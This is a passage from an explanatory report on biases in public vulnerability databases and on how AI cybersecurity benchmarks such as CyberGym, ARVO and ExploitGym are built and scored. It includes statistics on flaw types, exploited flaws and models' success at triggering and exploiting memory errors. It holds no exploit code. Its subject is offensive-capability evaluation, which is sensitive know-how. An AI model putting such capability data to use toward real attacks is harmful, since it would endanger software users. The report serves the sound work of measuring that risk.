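Most of the 23,907 bugs were not serious security flaws. About half mainly caused a crash, a hang or excessive memory use. The share with a CVE is higher for the most dangerous types but still low. By the paper's counts, 40 of 438 writes outside a buffer had a CVE (9%), and so did 16 of 1,590 reads outside a buffer (1%). The true rates may be somewhat higher, because a CVE record doesn't have to link to the fuzzer's report.

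Ding and Le Goues suggest that developers without a security background may not know why CVEs matter, or may not want to go through the process of getting one. Some bugs may also lack CVEs because they were found and fixed quickly. OSS-Fuzz typically found a bug within five days of its introduction, and developers typically fixed it within another five or six. Some of these bugs probably never reached a released version, so users had nothing to update.

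Even within a project, fuzzing reports and CVEs tend to cover different kinds of flaw. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) examined 18,794 OSS-Fuzz reports from projects that had at least one CVE with a listed flaw type. Only 9.2% of the reports matched the type of a CVE from the same project. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since reports from a project with a single CVE can match only one type or a few related ones.

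*CyberGym* takes its 1,507 tasks from OSS-Fuzz, and at rates like these most of them probably have no CVE. The benchmark's builders also used AI agents to find 34 new flaws, which they reported to the maintainers. When the paper was written, they had received CVEs for four of the flaws (about 12%), and maintainers had patched ten. This was an early count, and more CVEs may have followed.

### Flaws recorded in China and Japan

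A flaw can meet every requirement for a public record in one country and still have no CVE. *A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the US database with one from Japan and one from China. The Boston University team collected over 500,000 entries from late 2014 to January 2024 and matched them by CVE number. They also compared flaw types, severity scores, products, dates and reference links.

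| Database | Entries | Entries with no match in the NVD |
|---|---|---|
| NVD (United States) | 221,486 | Not applicable |
| CNVD (China) | 111,243 | 23,820 (21.4%) |
| JVNDB (Japan) | 223,690 | 447 (0.2%) |

The Japanese database imports CVE records from the NVD, so nearly all its entries match CVE records. Its few unmatched entries mostly concern Japanese suppliers, especially Hitachi. The Chinese database also imports some CVE records, but it operates independently of the CNAs. Chinese law requires suppliers to report flaws in their products to Chinese authorities, so a Chinese company can meet its legal duty without requesting a CVE.

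About 73% of the unmatched Chinese entries concern Chinese content management systems, such as SEMCMS and SEACMS, which people use to build and run websites. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, accounts for 26.9% of the unmatched entries but 3.7% of the shared ones. Buffer overflows make up only 1.5% of the unmatched entries. The Chinese database has no standard flaw types, so the researchers inferred them from translated descriptions. They checked this method against the NVD using the shared entries, where 95.4% of the descriptions that mentioned SQL injection had the matching CWE.

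The 21.4% figure probably slightly overestimates the share of flaws without a CVE. The researchers found 247 Chinese entries that listed a CVE number only in their links, not in the field used for matching. Other entries may describe flaws that have a CVE but never mention the number. But these errors would have to be very large to explain the difference in SQL injection. A model's score on CVE-based tasks is weak evidence of how well it would perform on Chinese web software.

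Lin and colleagues advise researchers to treat the Chinese database's flaw types as approximate. They also advise against comparing its severity scores directly with newer ones, because it uses only CVSS 2.0. They recommend confirming its unmatched entries in other advisories or datasets. That will often be difficult, since 76.6% of those entries have no reference link.

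## Which flaw types, languages and projects dominate the records

Web flaws are common in the CVE list, even though it may lack Chinese web software. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted 48,185 CVEs for 2025. More than 8,000 of them, about one in six, were cross-site scripting flaws. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, assigned 7,007 CVEs, more than any other CNA. The Linux kernel had the most CVEs of any product, ahead of Windows 10 and Android.

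A random sample of 100 CVEs from 2025 would therefore contain about 15 that Patchstack assigned. A ranking by product can obscure this because WordPress flaws are spread across so many separate add-ons that none appears among Gamblin's top five products.

### The WordPress effect

WordPress is free software for building websites. Plugins add functions such as a shop or a contact form, and themes change a site's appearance. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counted 11,334 new flaws in 2025, 91% of them in plugins and 9% in themes. Only six were in the core program that every WordPress site runs.

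Much of the growth in WordPress records dates from June 2021, when Patchstack and its competitor Wordfence became CNAs. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, writes that Patchstack's output alone noticeably affected the 2025 total. The three busiest CNAs that year were Patchstack, the database company VulDB and the Linux kernel team. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, told The Stack that future growth will probably depend on a few busy CNAs that mostly handle flaws in other people's software. If one of them changed its priorities, the makeup of the whole CVE list would change.

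Many of the affected plugins have few users. Wordfence's *The World’s Leading Quality WordPress Vulnerability Intelligence Provider* (2025) reported that 73.8% of the flaws that Patchstack had published so far that year were in software with fewer than 1,000 active installations. Wordfence used the figure to argue that Patchstack, a rival, puts volume first, so the figure deserves some caution.

Duplicate records further inflate the counts for some groups. Jericho describes researchers who "farm" CVEs from hobby projects in PHP, the language of WordPress and many other web applications. A project's author republishes the same code with a new look and for a different purpose, and the researchers request a new CVE for the same flaw in each copy. Flaws in home routers can also be recorded twice, because one report may name the faulty function and another only the parameter that triggers the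 flaw. Even experienced analysts struggle to see that both reports describe the same flaw.

### What a high count reflects

Cross-site scripting is common partly because so much software displays text that users have typed. It is also easy to find, because a tester can enter a harmless script in a comment form, reload the page and see whether the script runs. A tester can look for a missing permission check by logging in as an ordinary user and repeating a request that only an administrator should be able to make. Finding a use-after-free flaw in a web browser usually takes much more equipment and skill.

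Counts also rise when people start looking for flaws in new places. Researchers have studied paid WordPress plugins less because the code is harder to obtain. In 2025 Patchstack deliberately examined marketplaces for paid components, and it received 1,983 valid reports about paid or partly paid ones, 29% of all its reports. It rated 76% of these flaws as usable in real attacks. Largely because of the paid components, more high-severity WordPress flaws were found that year than in the previous two years combined, though many of them had probably existed earlier.

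A single project can noticeably change a CNA's output. According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, the company published 2,903 CVEs in 2025. Of these, 130 concerned WeGIA, whose developers had never published a CVE through GitHub before. XWiki had the second most, with 40.

These counts don't adjust for the amount of code. Suppose Songjar has four CVEs in 20,000 lines of code, while an invented operating system has 4,000 CVEs in 40 million lines. The operating system has a thousand times as many CVEs, but only 100 per million lines to Songjar's 200. Both rates include only reported flaws, so if a researcher had spent a month on Songjar and nobody had looked hard at the operating system, the operating system could actually have more flaws per line.

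Counting vulnerable packages instead of advisories can also reverse a comparison of real ecosystems. An earlier GitHub count, covering the years up to 2024, listed 4,238 advisories for Composer, which distributes PHP packages, and 3,653 for npm, which distributes JavaScript packages, so PHP looks worse. But the Composer advisories affected 812 packages and the npm advisories 2,652, which makes JavaScript look worse. The denominator of a proper rate would need to include every package, even those that nobody has examined.

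Changes in labelling can look like changes in software. Each year MITRE lists the 25 most important flaw types, ranked by number of CVEs and average severity. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, earlier lists converted every label to a simplified set of 130 types, while the 2025 list kept the labels that CNAs and others supplied. Songjar's stack overflow would have counted under a broader type in earlier lists and as CWE-121 in the 2025 list. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, stack and heap overflows are ranked separately for the first time, while the broader out-of-bounds write fell from second place to fifth. Someone who looked only at out-of-bounds writes might wrongly conclude that memory errors were becoming rarer.

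### Inferring the language

CVE records have no field for the programming language, so researchers have to infer it. If a record links to a fix, they can look at the names of the changed files, but this works only for open-source projects that document their fixes. Researchers commonly use the package registry instead. For example, a flaw in a pip package is probably in Python code, and one in a Maven package probably in Java.

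Of GitHub's 4,101 reviewed advisories from 2025, 22% were for Java, 19% for PHP, 17% each for Go and Python, 15% for JavaScript and 4% for Rust. Go's share was about six percentage points higher than in the database as a whole. This was mostly because GitHub had gone back over Go packages to look for advisories it had missed, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Go code had become less secure.

GitHub reviews advisories only for packages in the registries it supports, and none of those registries is for C or C++. These shares therefore omit both languages and do not describe the CVE list as a whole. Even among the CVEs that GitHub itself published in 2025, more concerned software outside the supported registries (1,480) than inside them (1,423).

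PHP's true share is also much larger than its 19% of GitHub's small set of advisories suggests. Site owners normally install WordPress plugins from WordPress's own directory or a marketplace, not through Composer. Patchstack alone assigned nearly nine times as many CVEs in 2025 as GitHub's set had Composer advisories. PHP may well be the most common language in recent CVE records, although none of these sources measures this directly.

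The share of C and C++ is harder to estimate. Memory errors are a clue, since these languages leave most memory checks to the programmer, as in Songjar's missing length check. But C programs also have other kinds of flaw, and Rust programs can have memory errors in code that switches off the language's safety checks. Using memory errors to count C and C++ flaws would therefore miss some of them and include some flaws from other languages.

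*Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) found an average of 3.96 flaws per vulnerable package in C and C++, compared with 4.92 in Composer, 1.75 in npm and 1.70 in Go. The C, C++ and PHP flaws were concentrated in a few important packages. A test with 100 tasks in C could therefore draw on only a handful of projects, and a model whose training data covered those projects well would get an inflated score.

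Typical flaws also differ by language. Cross-site scripting was the most common flaw type in GitHub's advisories for 2025, with 672 advisories (16%), and none of the top ten types were memory errors. An evaluation that used these advisories to represent open-source software would leave out most of the flaws that fuzzers are good at finding.

### The flaws that attackers use

The mix of exploited flaws looks very different from the mix across all records. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* covers 39,080 CVEs from June 2024 to June 2025, and its *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* examines the 182 of them that appeared in the KEV catalogue. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* uses the same records and scoring for both groups, so they can be compared directly.

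The table shows the share of each group with a given label. The first column uses label counts that Scott Helme, who runs a web security company, made from MITRE's data. The last column uses the 2,213 flaws in Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* for the final quarter of 2025.

| Flaw type | All CVEs | Exploited flaws (KEV) | WordPress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 18.7% | 3.8% | 29.7% |
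| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 9.6% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Missing permission check (CWE-862) | 5.6% | 0% | 27.6% |
| Forged request from a logged-in user's browser (CWE-352) | 4.3% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (CWE-22) | 2.5% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Injection of operating-system commands (CWE-78) | 1.9% | 11.0% | 1.2% or less |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects (CWE-502) | 1.6% | 6.0% | 1.2% or less |
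| Sensitive function that needs no login (CWE-306) | 0.9% | 6.0% | 1.2% or less |
| Memory errors (six types) | 9.9% | 21.4% | Not in the top ten |

The memory errors are out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free, and three kinds of buffer overflow. A CVE can have more than one label, so the combined shares may be slightly too high. The first column is approximate because Helme's counts for the 25 types add up to about 4% less than MITRE's total. In the KEV column, each flaw counts for half a percentage point.

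The top four types in the table account for about 38% of all CVEs and 72% of WordPress flaws, but only 6% of exploited flaws. A hypothetical model that solves 90% of these web flaws and 40% of all other flaws would score about 59% on a test with the same mix as all CVEs, 76% on the WordPress mix and 43% on the exploited mix.

The chance of exploitation also varies by flaw type. Of the 748 CVEs for operating-system command injection, 20 (2.7%) were in the KEV catalogue, compared with 7 of 7,303 (0.1%) for cross-site scripting. This makes sense because command injection can give an attacker control of a server, while cross-site scripting usually affects one visitor's browser at a time. A test built from a random sample of CVEs would contain about ten cross-site scripting tasks for each command injection task.

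Some attacks leave far less evidence than others, so the KEV catalogue is not a random sample of attacks. MITRE notes that a forged request may begin with a malicious link outside the victim's network, where the victim's monitoring tools can't detect it. Attacks on permission checks are also hard to spot because, according to Patchstack, they look like the normal traffic of a logged-in user.

Attackers do exploit missing permission checks, despite the zero count. Faulty access control was the most exploited type of WordPress flaw in 2025, according to Patchstack. In the last three months of the year, Wordfence blocked 8.1 million requests aimed at a missing permission check in one plugin, Hunk Companion. The two companies see these attacks because their products run on WordPress sites. The KEV catalogue reflects other priorities. Of its 245 additions in 2025, 39 were for Microsoft products,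 nine for Apple and eight for Cisco, according to Black Kite's *2025 vs. 2024*.

Open-source packages are also rare in the catalogue, which contained only 18 of the flaws in GitHub's 4,101 advisories. Testing a model on exploited flaws therefore requires sources besides package advisories, including commercial products whose source code is not available.

The definition of "exploited" also matters. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), a study for the security firm Securin, examined 1,654 CVEs from 2026 with published exploits. Memory errors made up 9.8% of the flaw labels in this group, compared with 18.4% in all 2026 CVEs. In the KEV comparison, by contrast, memory errors were more common among exploited flaws than among all flaws. The two studies cover different years and use different categories, but a likely reason for the disagreement is that a published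 exploit may never have been used in an attack. Exploits for web flaws are often short and easy to write, whereas an attacker with a working browser exploit has good reason to keep it private.

### How the mix changed in 2026

AI tools appear to be finding a different mix of flaws than people and older tools did. The best-known evidence is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 50% of the flaws the group identified as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution (running an attacker's code on someone else's machine over a network), compared with 26% of other CVEs.

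The risk ratings differed too. Google's analysts use their own scale rather than CVSS, and Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, gives the full breakdown:

- Low risk: 39% of the flaws that AI probably found, and 69% of the others.
- Medium risk: 58% and 28%.
- High risk: 4% and 3%.

Most of the difference is thus between low and medium risk. The high-risk shares are almost the same.

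Google thinks much of the pattern comes from where researchers point their AI agents. According to Antipov, researchers direct the agents at critical components, C and C++ libraries and hypervisors (programs that run several virtual computers on one machine). The agents can also build test environments for fuzzing and follow complicated sequences of operations, which helps them find memory and logic errors that static analysers miss. The comparison group includes thousands of minor flaws in WordPress plugins and the Linux kernel. To separate the effect of the tool from that of the target, someone would have to run AI agents and older tools on the same code.

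Finders may also be more likely to mention AI when the flaw is impressive, and Google says that public data undercounts AI-found flaws. If the AI-found flaws missing from the count are mostly minor, the true difference is smaller than the study suggests.

Verma also found that memory errors made up 50.1% of the flaw labels among 186 AI-found CVEs, compared with 18.4% for all 2026 CVEs. Injection flaws made up 4.2% of the labels for AI-found CVEs and 23.0% for all 2026 CVEs. Elsewhere the same article gives 57.7% and 19.0% for memory errors, and 3.8% and 20.1% for injection, without explaining the discrepancy. Both sets show large differences in the same direction. The 186 CVEs are less than 0.5% of the 40,323 in the study, so flaws publicly credited to AI can't have changed the overall mix much by themselves.

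By Google's measure of risk, the overall mix has changed only modestly so far. High-risk flaws rose from 131 in January 2026 to 350 in August, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Because total disclosures more than doubled, the high-risk share rose only from 2.6% to 3.3%. Google attributed the increase to a wider range of affected suppliers and to suppliers that publish many flaws at once. Greig (2026), in *Google*, names the router maker Totolink and the software company Oracle among the suppliers behind much of the year's growth in disclosures.

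The mix of projects changed more visibly. In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity reports that disclosures in early 2026 were up on the same period of 2025 by 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 170% for the Apache projects and 157% for Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Garrity says the increases are consistent with wider use of AI, but that AI does not necessarily explain all of them. Browsers contain a lot of C++ code, so the growth in browser disclosures probably adds memory errors to the records.

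Growth elsewhere changes the mix in different ways. GitHub received four times as many reports in the first three months of 2026 as in the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily, and they covered more than twice as many code repositories. No project accounted for more than about 7% of the reports. The number of WordPress flaws also kept growing. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 2,738 in the first quarter, up 24% from the quarter before. About 5,000 CVEs from January to August mentioned the Linux kernel, Antipov reports, and Google knew of none that attackers had used before the flaw became public.

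AI software has become a sizeable source of CVEs. Google counted 2,076 in AI systems from January 2025 to August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in the last eight months. Mascellino reports that 782 of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks for coordinating AI agents. Attackers can typically use the flaws to run code, inject commands or bypass access checks, according to Antipov, but have exploited only a handful so far. A test that uses only records from before 2025 would contain very few flaws of this kind.

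## What is lost when records are turned into tests

Most public vulnerability records never become executable tasks. To make one from Songjar's record, a benchmark builder needs the source code, the change that fixed the flaw, a copy of version 2.3 that still compiles, the 201-byte file that triggers the overflow, and a checker that detects success. If any of these is missing, the builder usually leaves the flaw out. This is a second round of selection, after the one that determines which flaws get a record.

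### How many flaws drop out

Nong and colleagues gathered several counts of these losses in their survey:

- 78.9% of CVEs have no public proof of concept. The figure comes from a 2025 study by Dang and colleagues, who also found that existing reports leave out about 30% of what a reader needs to reproduce the flaw.
- 70.2% of CVE patches contain no test files, according to a study of 26,803 CVEs.
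- VulnRepairEval, a benchmark for repairing flaws, kept 23 of 448 CVEs (5%). Its builders went through about 2,500 sources and ended up with 23 Python flaws that had a working proof of concept and suited automatic testing.

Multiplying these figures would be a mistake, because they come from different samples and the losses overlap. A CVE whose patch has no test may well also lack a proof of concept.

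Test builders who use only new flaws, to avoid contamination, have even fewer to choose from. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated repair, cites a 2020 count by Householder and colleagues in which only 4.1% of 75,807 CVEs had a public proof of concept within a year of disclosure.

Builders can write the missing proofs of concept themselves, but this is slow. *ARVO* cites a project in which people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws, or nearly ten hours per flaw. Relying on proofs written by hand can also make the test too easy. Magneto's developers, whose system is also in the survey, reused flaws from two older benchmarks but kept only 20 of 52, because they could not exploit the rest by hand. Flaws that experts cannot exploit are probably hard for models too, so excluding them is likely to raise the score.

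Old code is often difficult to compile because the libraries it needs have changed or moved. ARVO sampled 100 flaws at random from OSS-Fuzz and tried to rebuild the code and trigger each flaw, using both Google's official tool and its own.

| Components in the program | Flaws in the sample | Reproduced with ARVO | Reproduced with Google's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47 | 41 (87%) | 27 (57%) |
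| Two to four | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 (34%) |
| Five or more | 24 | 21 (88%) | 0 (0%) |
| All programs | 100 | 81 (81%) | 37 (37%) |

Google's tool restores the old version of the main program but not of the libraries it depends on. ARVO restores both and replaces dead download links. A benchmark built from this sample with Google's tool would contain no flaws from programs with five or more components, such as the image editor ImageMagick, which has 15. If such programs are harder for models to analyze, the benchmark's scores would be too high.

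By June 2026, ARVO had reproduced 6,138 of 8,921 candidate flaws and located their fixes. The rest are missing partly because the work is unfinished, as some projects take hours to compile. Only 221 of the 6,138 flaws (3.6%) have a linked CVE, so results on ARVO's flaws may not hold for those on the CVE list.

### Losses when every flaw has a proof of concept

*CyberGym-E2E* also started from OSS-Fuzz, which supplies a proof of concept with each report, and still lost most of its candidates. The first step removed about half of them because the developer's message about the fix gave too little detail or covered several issues. This step is likely to remove more flaws from projects that don't mention security in these messages, as disclosure guidelines often recommend, than from other projects.

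About 1,400 candidates remained. The builders dropped about 200 more because they could not find the last vulnerable version or because the proof of concept did not behave as expected. An AI agent then tried to build each project and run its tests, which the benchmark needs to judge repairs. This left about 800 flaws. In most failures, the agent could not resolve compilation errors, found no tests, or changed the build scripts too heavily. Human experts accepted 74% of the remaining flaws, for an initial set of 615 tasks. The builders later processed more flaws and reached 920 tasks.

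Using an AI agent to build the test also creates a selection problem. Projects whose own tests the agent can't run may also be projects where a model struggles to write a working patch. Leaving them out would then raise the repair score.

The link is more direct in *ExploitGym*, which includes some flaws that people found by means other than fuzzing. These flaws came without triggering inputs, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the inputs and then checked them by hand. Any flaw that Opus 4.6 could not trigger was left out of this part of the benchmark. In the earlier formula, this means R depends on what a model can do, so R and Y are likely to be correlated.

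### The evidence ladder

Builders accept such losses because executable tasks give much better evidence that a flaw is real. Nong and colleagues call their ranking of this evidence the "evidence ladder". From weakest to strongest, it would look like this for Songjar:

1. The record says CWE-121. This shows only that somebody chose that category.
2. A dataset marks `read_title` as vulnerable. Somebody has asserted that this function contains a flaw, but the label does not say which line is wrong or whether an attacker can reach it.
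3. The patch adds a length check. A developer with the right to change the code thought the check was necessary, though other changes in the same patch may have nothing to do with security.
4. The 201-byte file makes the program crash. This demonstrates the overflow in the version and environment that the builder tested.

The survey lists two other kinds of data separately from the ladder. A written explanation of the flaw may be useful, but it is still an assertion. A crash log records what happened, but producing one requires already having the triggering file.

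Stronger evidence generally takes more work to produce, which limits the size of the datasets. Most of the executable benchmarks in the survey have between a few dozen and a few hundred flaws. VinJ, a tool that inserts flaws into code automatically, produced 686,000 samples, but only 69% were vulnerable.

The ladder ranks the evidence for each flaw, not how well a set of flaws represents the target population. Moving up the ladder tends to reduce labelling errors but worsen selection bias. For example, VulnRepairEval's 23 flaws are all real, but they are the few left after a long series of exclusions. A larger set of patch-derived labels would contain more mistakes but might have a more typical mix of flaws.

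### Building CyberGym

*CyberGym* became much larger than other executable benchmarks because OSS-Fuzz had already done the expensive part. Its builders turned OSS-Fuzz reports into tasks as follows:

1. OSS-Fuzz finds an input that crashes a program and saves it. It keeps rerunning the input on new versions and marks the flaw as fixed when the crash stops.
2. The builders search the code changes from the last day before that point to find the one that stopped the crash.
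3. They compile the program as it stood just before and just after the change, with sanitizers switched on.
4. GPT-4.1 reads the developer's message about the change. It rejects messages that neither describe the flaw nor say where it is, and messages that cover several fixes. It rewrites the rest as descriptions of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words.
5. The builders rerun the saved input on both versions and remove near-duplicates.

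The result is 1,507 tasks from 188 projects, based on flaws disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. The model receives the old source code, the description and a running copy of the program. It can submit input files, see what happens and try again. The checker accepts a file if a sanitizer reports a crash in the old version and none in the fixed one.

Ten projects supply 37.6% of the tasks. GNU Binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs, has 103, and Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files, has 88. The web server nginx has one task and OpenSSL has two. These counts reflect how many crashes fuzzers found and how many reports passed the filters, and they are a poor guide to how much damage a flaw in each program could do.

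Nearly all the code is in C or C++, and nearly all the flaws are memory errors. By the paper's count of crash types, about 59% of the tasks involve an invalid read, 19% the use of memory the program never filled in, and 14% an invalid write. Songjar's overflow is an invalid write, the type that usually gives an attacker the most control. According to the paper, however, the reported crash type may differ from the underlying mistake.

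CyberGym cannot contain a flaw that lets one Songjar customer see another's playlists, because it doesn't crash the program. For the same reason, CyberGym lacks faulty permission checks, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and most errors in a program's logic. The six main types of memory error made up about 10% of all CVEs and 21% of exploited ones in the MITRE data discussed earlier, so most recorded flaws are of kinds that CyberGym does not test.

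### From about 20% to 83%

In the original 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks without extended reasoning. GPT-5 solved 22.0% of a random subset of 300 tasks with extended reasoning. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 83.1%, or about 1,250 of the 1,507 tasks.

Larger budgets can explain part of such a rise. The 2025 runs stopped after 100 steps. On *CyberGym-E2E*, where a model must find, trigger and repair a flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 37.9% of tasks with a $10 limit per task and on 62.6% with no spending limit. Comparisons over time should therefore report the budget with each score.

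A CyberGym score of 83.1% is strong evidence that a model can turn a short description of a known memory error into an input that triggers it. This is a considerable ability, because the median CyberGym program has 387,491 lines of code. The score is weaker evidence that the model can find flaws unaided, since GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it.

The score is also weak evidence of an ability to write exploits. *ExploitGym* includes 520 flaws in ordinary programs, most of them from CyberGym's collection. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 107 of the 520 (21%) within two hours, with standard defences switched off. When the researchers reran the successful tasks with the defences on, 25 still succeeded. Some of the other flaws may be impossible to exploit, so even a perfect attacker might score well below 100%.

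A CyberGym score also doesn't measure a model's ability on flaw types missing from the test. Suppose memory errors are 21.4% of exploited flaws, as in the MITRE data, and a model solves 83.1% of them. If its ability on other types is unknown, its success rate on all exploited flaws could be anywhere from 18% to 96%. A perfect CyberGym score would change the range to 21–100%, which is just as wide. Once a model does well on CyberGym, further progress there is much less informative than even a small test of other flaw types.

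### Why memory errors dominate executable tests

One sanitizer can check thousands of flaws in hundreds of programs, because reading outside an array is an error in all of them. A test for permission flaws depends on who may do what in a particular program, so somebody usually has to write it by hand. Builders who want a large benchmark therefore have a strong reason to choose memory errors.

Crash-based checkers also exclude some memory errors. ARVO accepts only flaws that crash the program every time it receives the saved input. Many race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of two operations, do not meet this requirement. When ARVO tested its method on 100 Linux kernel reports, 78 reproduced, two failed to build, and 20 ran but did not crash in the time allowed. Most of those 20 were race conditions.

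Other benchmarks cover more kinds of flaw but are smaller. CVE-Bench, in which models attack web applications, has 40 tasks. BountyBench, whose flaws come from bug bounty programmes, also has 40, each prepared by hand. SEC-bench uses a sanitizer to test whether models can trigger and repair 200 flaws.

PatchEval, a repair benchmark, provides runnable tests for 230 CVEs in Python, JavaScript and Go. Tran and colleagues found 176 with both an attack test and ordinary unit tests, and used 169 after removing seven whose tests did not compile. The most common types were path traversal (27 CVEs), which gives access to files outside the permitted folder, and code injection (26). Another 12 were labelled as improper authorisation and 10 as missing authorisation. Authorisation flaws can therefore become executable tasks if someone writes a suitable test for each.

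| Benchmark and size | Source of the flaws | Language | Flaw types | What the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberGym* (1,507) | OSS-Fuzz | C, C++ | Memory errors | A crash before the fix and none after it |
| *CyberGym-E2E* (920) | OSS-Fuzz | C, C++ | Memory errors | A crash that the model's own patch stops, with the project's tests still passing |
| *ARVO* (6,138 flaws, no tasks) | OSS-Fuzz | C, C++ | Memory errors | The saved input crashes the old version but not the fixed one |
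| *ExploitGym* (898) | OSS-Fuzz and other public reports, including browser and kernel bug trackers | Mainly C, C++ | Mainly memory errors | The model obtains a protected secret, and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw |
| SEC-bench (200) | Past flaws in 29 open-source projects | C, C++ | Memory errors | A sanitizer crash, or a patch that stops it |
| PatchEval (230) | CVEs | Python, JavaScript, Go | Injection, path traversal, authorisation and others | A patch that stops the attack, with unit tests still passing |
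| CVE-Bench (40) | Critical CVEs in the NVD | Various | Web flaws | A successful attack on the application |
| BountyBench (40) | Bug bounty programmes | Various | Mixed | A successful attack, or a patch that stops it |

The four largest collections in the table, ARVO, CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and ExploitGym, all draw heavily on OSS-Fuzz. They also share flaws with each other. CyberGym's 1,507 flaws include 1,368 from ARVO, and ExploitGym draws on CyberGym. A model that does well on one collection will probably do well on the others for the same reasons, so agreement between their scores is weak evidence of how well it handles flaws that fuzzers don't find.

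### What counts as success

A stricter checker can change a score as much as a different choice of flaws. On *ExploitGym*, Claude Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210. When the researchers excluded attacks that used a different flaw from the intended one, the totals fell to 157 and 120, and the gap between the models grew from 16 tasks to 37.

The stricter count is better for judging how serious a particular flaw is. The looser count may be more relevant to a company worried about misuse, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw gives them access.

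*CyberGym-E2E* reports both kinds of result. GPT-5.4 found, triggered and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of the 920 tasks, but its patch also stopped the original crash in only 22.2%. The higher figure measures how often the model can find and fix at least one flaw in a project, while only the lower figure measures its success on the flaws the builders selected.

CyberGym's checker can also reject useful discoveries. In the original tests, it counted 759 of the agents' inputs as failures because they crashed the fixed version of a program. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unknown flaws.

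### How far the mix moves a score

In CyberGym's original tests, agents solved only around 10% of the tasks whose triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, and these tasks made up 65.7% of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% overall, so it must have solved roughly a third of the tasks with shorter inputs. It would have scored about three times as high on a benchmark with only short inputs as on one with only long inputs.

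The length of an input is a rough guide to difficulty. A longer input often means that the program expects a complicated file format, which the model has to get right before it can reach the flaw. But Songjar's 201-byte file would fall into the harder group, even though a person could write it in a minute.

The type of memory error mattered less. Among the ten most common crash types, *CyberGym* reports success rates for Claude Sonnet 4 ranging from 10.6% for reads outside a stack array to 25.0% for writes outside a stack array. Those two groups have only 66 and 52 tasks, and the gap between the best and worst of ten groups tends to exaggerate the real differences. Most of the other types were close to the average. Flaw type could still matter in general, because the comparison includes only types that a sanitizer can detect.

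Differences between kinds of software can change which model comes first. The table gives results from *ExploitGym* with defences switched off.

| Software | Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 71 (14%) |
| V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 185 | 38 (21%) | 27 (15%) |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 22 (11%) |

Mythos Preview leads overall, but GPT-5.5 leads on the kernel. If the builders had included only kernel flaws, the ranking would have been reversed.

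Models exploited V8 flaws reported by people more often than those found by ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system. The researchers suggest that people tend to report flaws with a clear security impact, while many fuzzer crashes are hard to turn into attacks. A test built mainly from fuzzing reports may therefore underestimate how well a model can exploit the flaws attackers would choose.

Repair results also vary between benchmarks. Tran and colleagues used the same repair system to test two models on PatchEval and on 35 flaws in C programs from another benchmark, VulnLoc+. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 71.6% on PatchEval and GPT-5.6-Luna scored 39.6%. On the C flaws, they scored 62.9% and 51.4% respectively, a difference of only four flaws. VulnLoc+ also has no unit tests, so a patch that stops the attack but breaks the program would still count as a success.

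## Checking for wrong labels and faulty tasks

A test can contain the right mix of flaws and still give a wrong score because it marks some answers incorrectly. In labelled-code datasets, this usually happens because a function has the wrong label. In an executable test, the description may refer to one flaw while the checker gives credit for finding another. A few public records describe flaws that never existed.

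### How a patch-derived label goes wrong

Unrelated tidying in a security fix, such as the change to Songjar's volume slider, creates wrong patch-derived labels. Changes that belong to the fix can create them too. If Songjar's developers make `read_title` report an error when a title is too long, they must also change the function that calls it to handle the error. A simple script would mark the calling function as vulnerable, even though it was never flawed.

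The flaw can also lie outside the changed code. Suppose the developers instead reject long titles in the function that opens song files, and leave `read_title` alone. The script marks the file-opening function as vulnerable because the fix changed it, and marks `read_title` as safe even though the overflow happens there. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) cites a study in which about a quarter of the flaws were fixed in a different function from the one where they took effect.

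Some functions can't be judged vulnerable or safe by reading them in isolation. Risse and his co-authors give the example of a function in TensorFlow Lite, a program for running machine-learning models, that divides by a number its caller supplies. If the number is zero, the program crashes. The flaw has a CVE, but nobody who reads only this function can tell whether a caller ever passes zero.

"Safe" labels have a different weakness, since they usually mean only that no flaw is known. A function labeled safe in this year's dataset may get a CVE next year.

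### What the audits found

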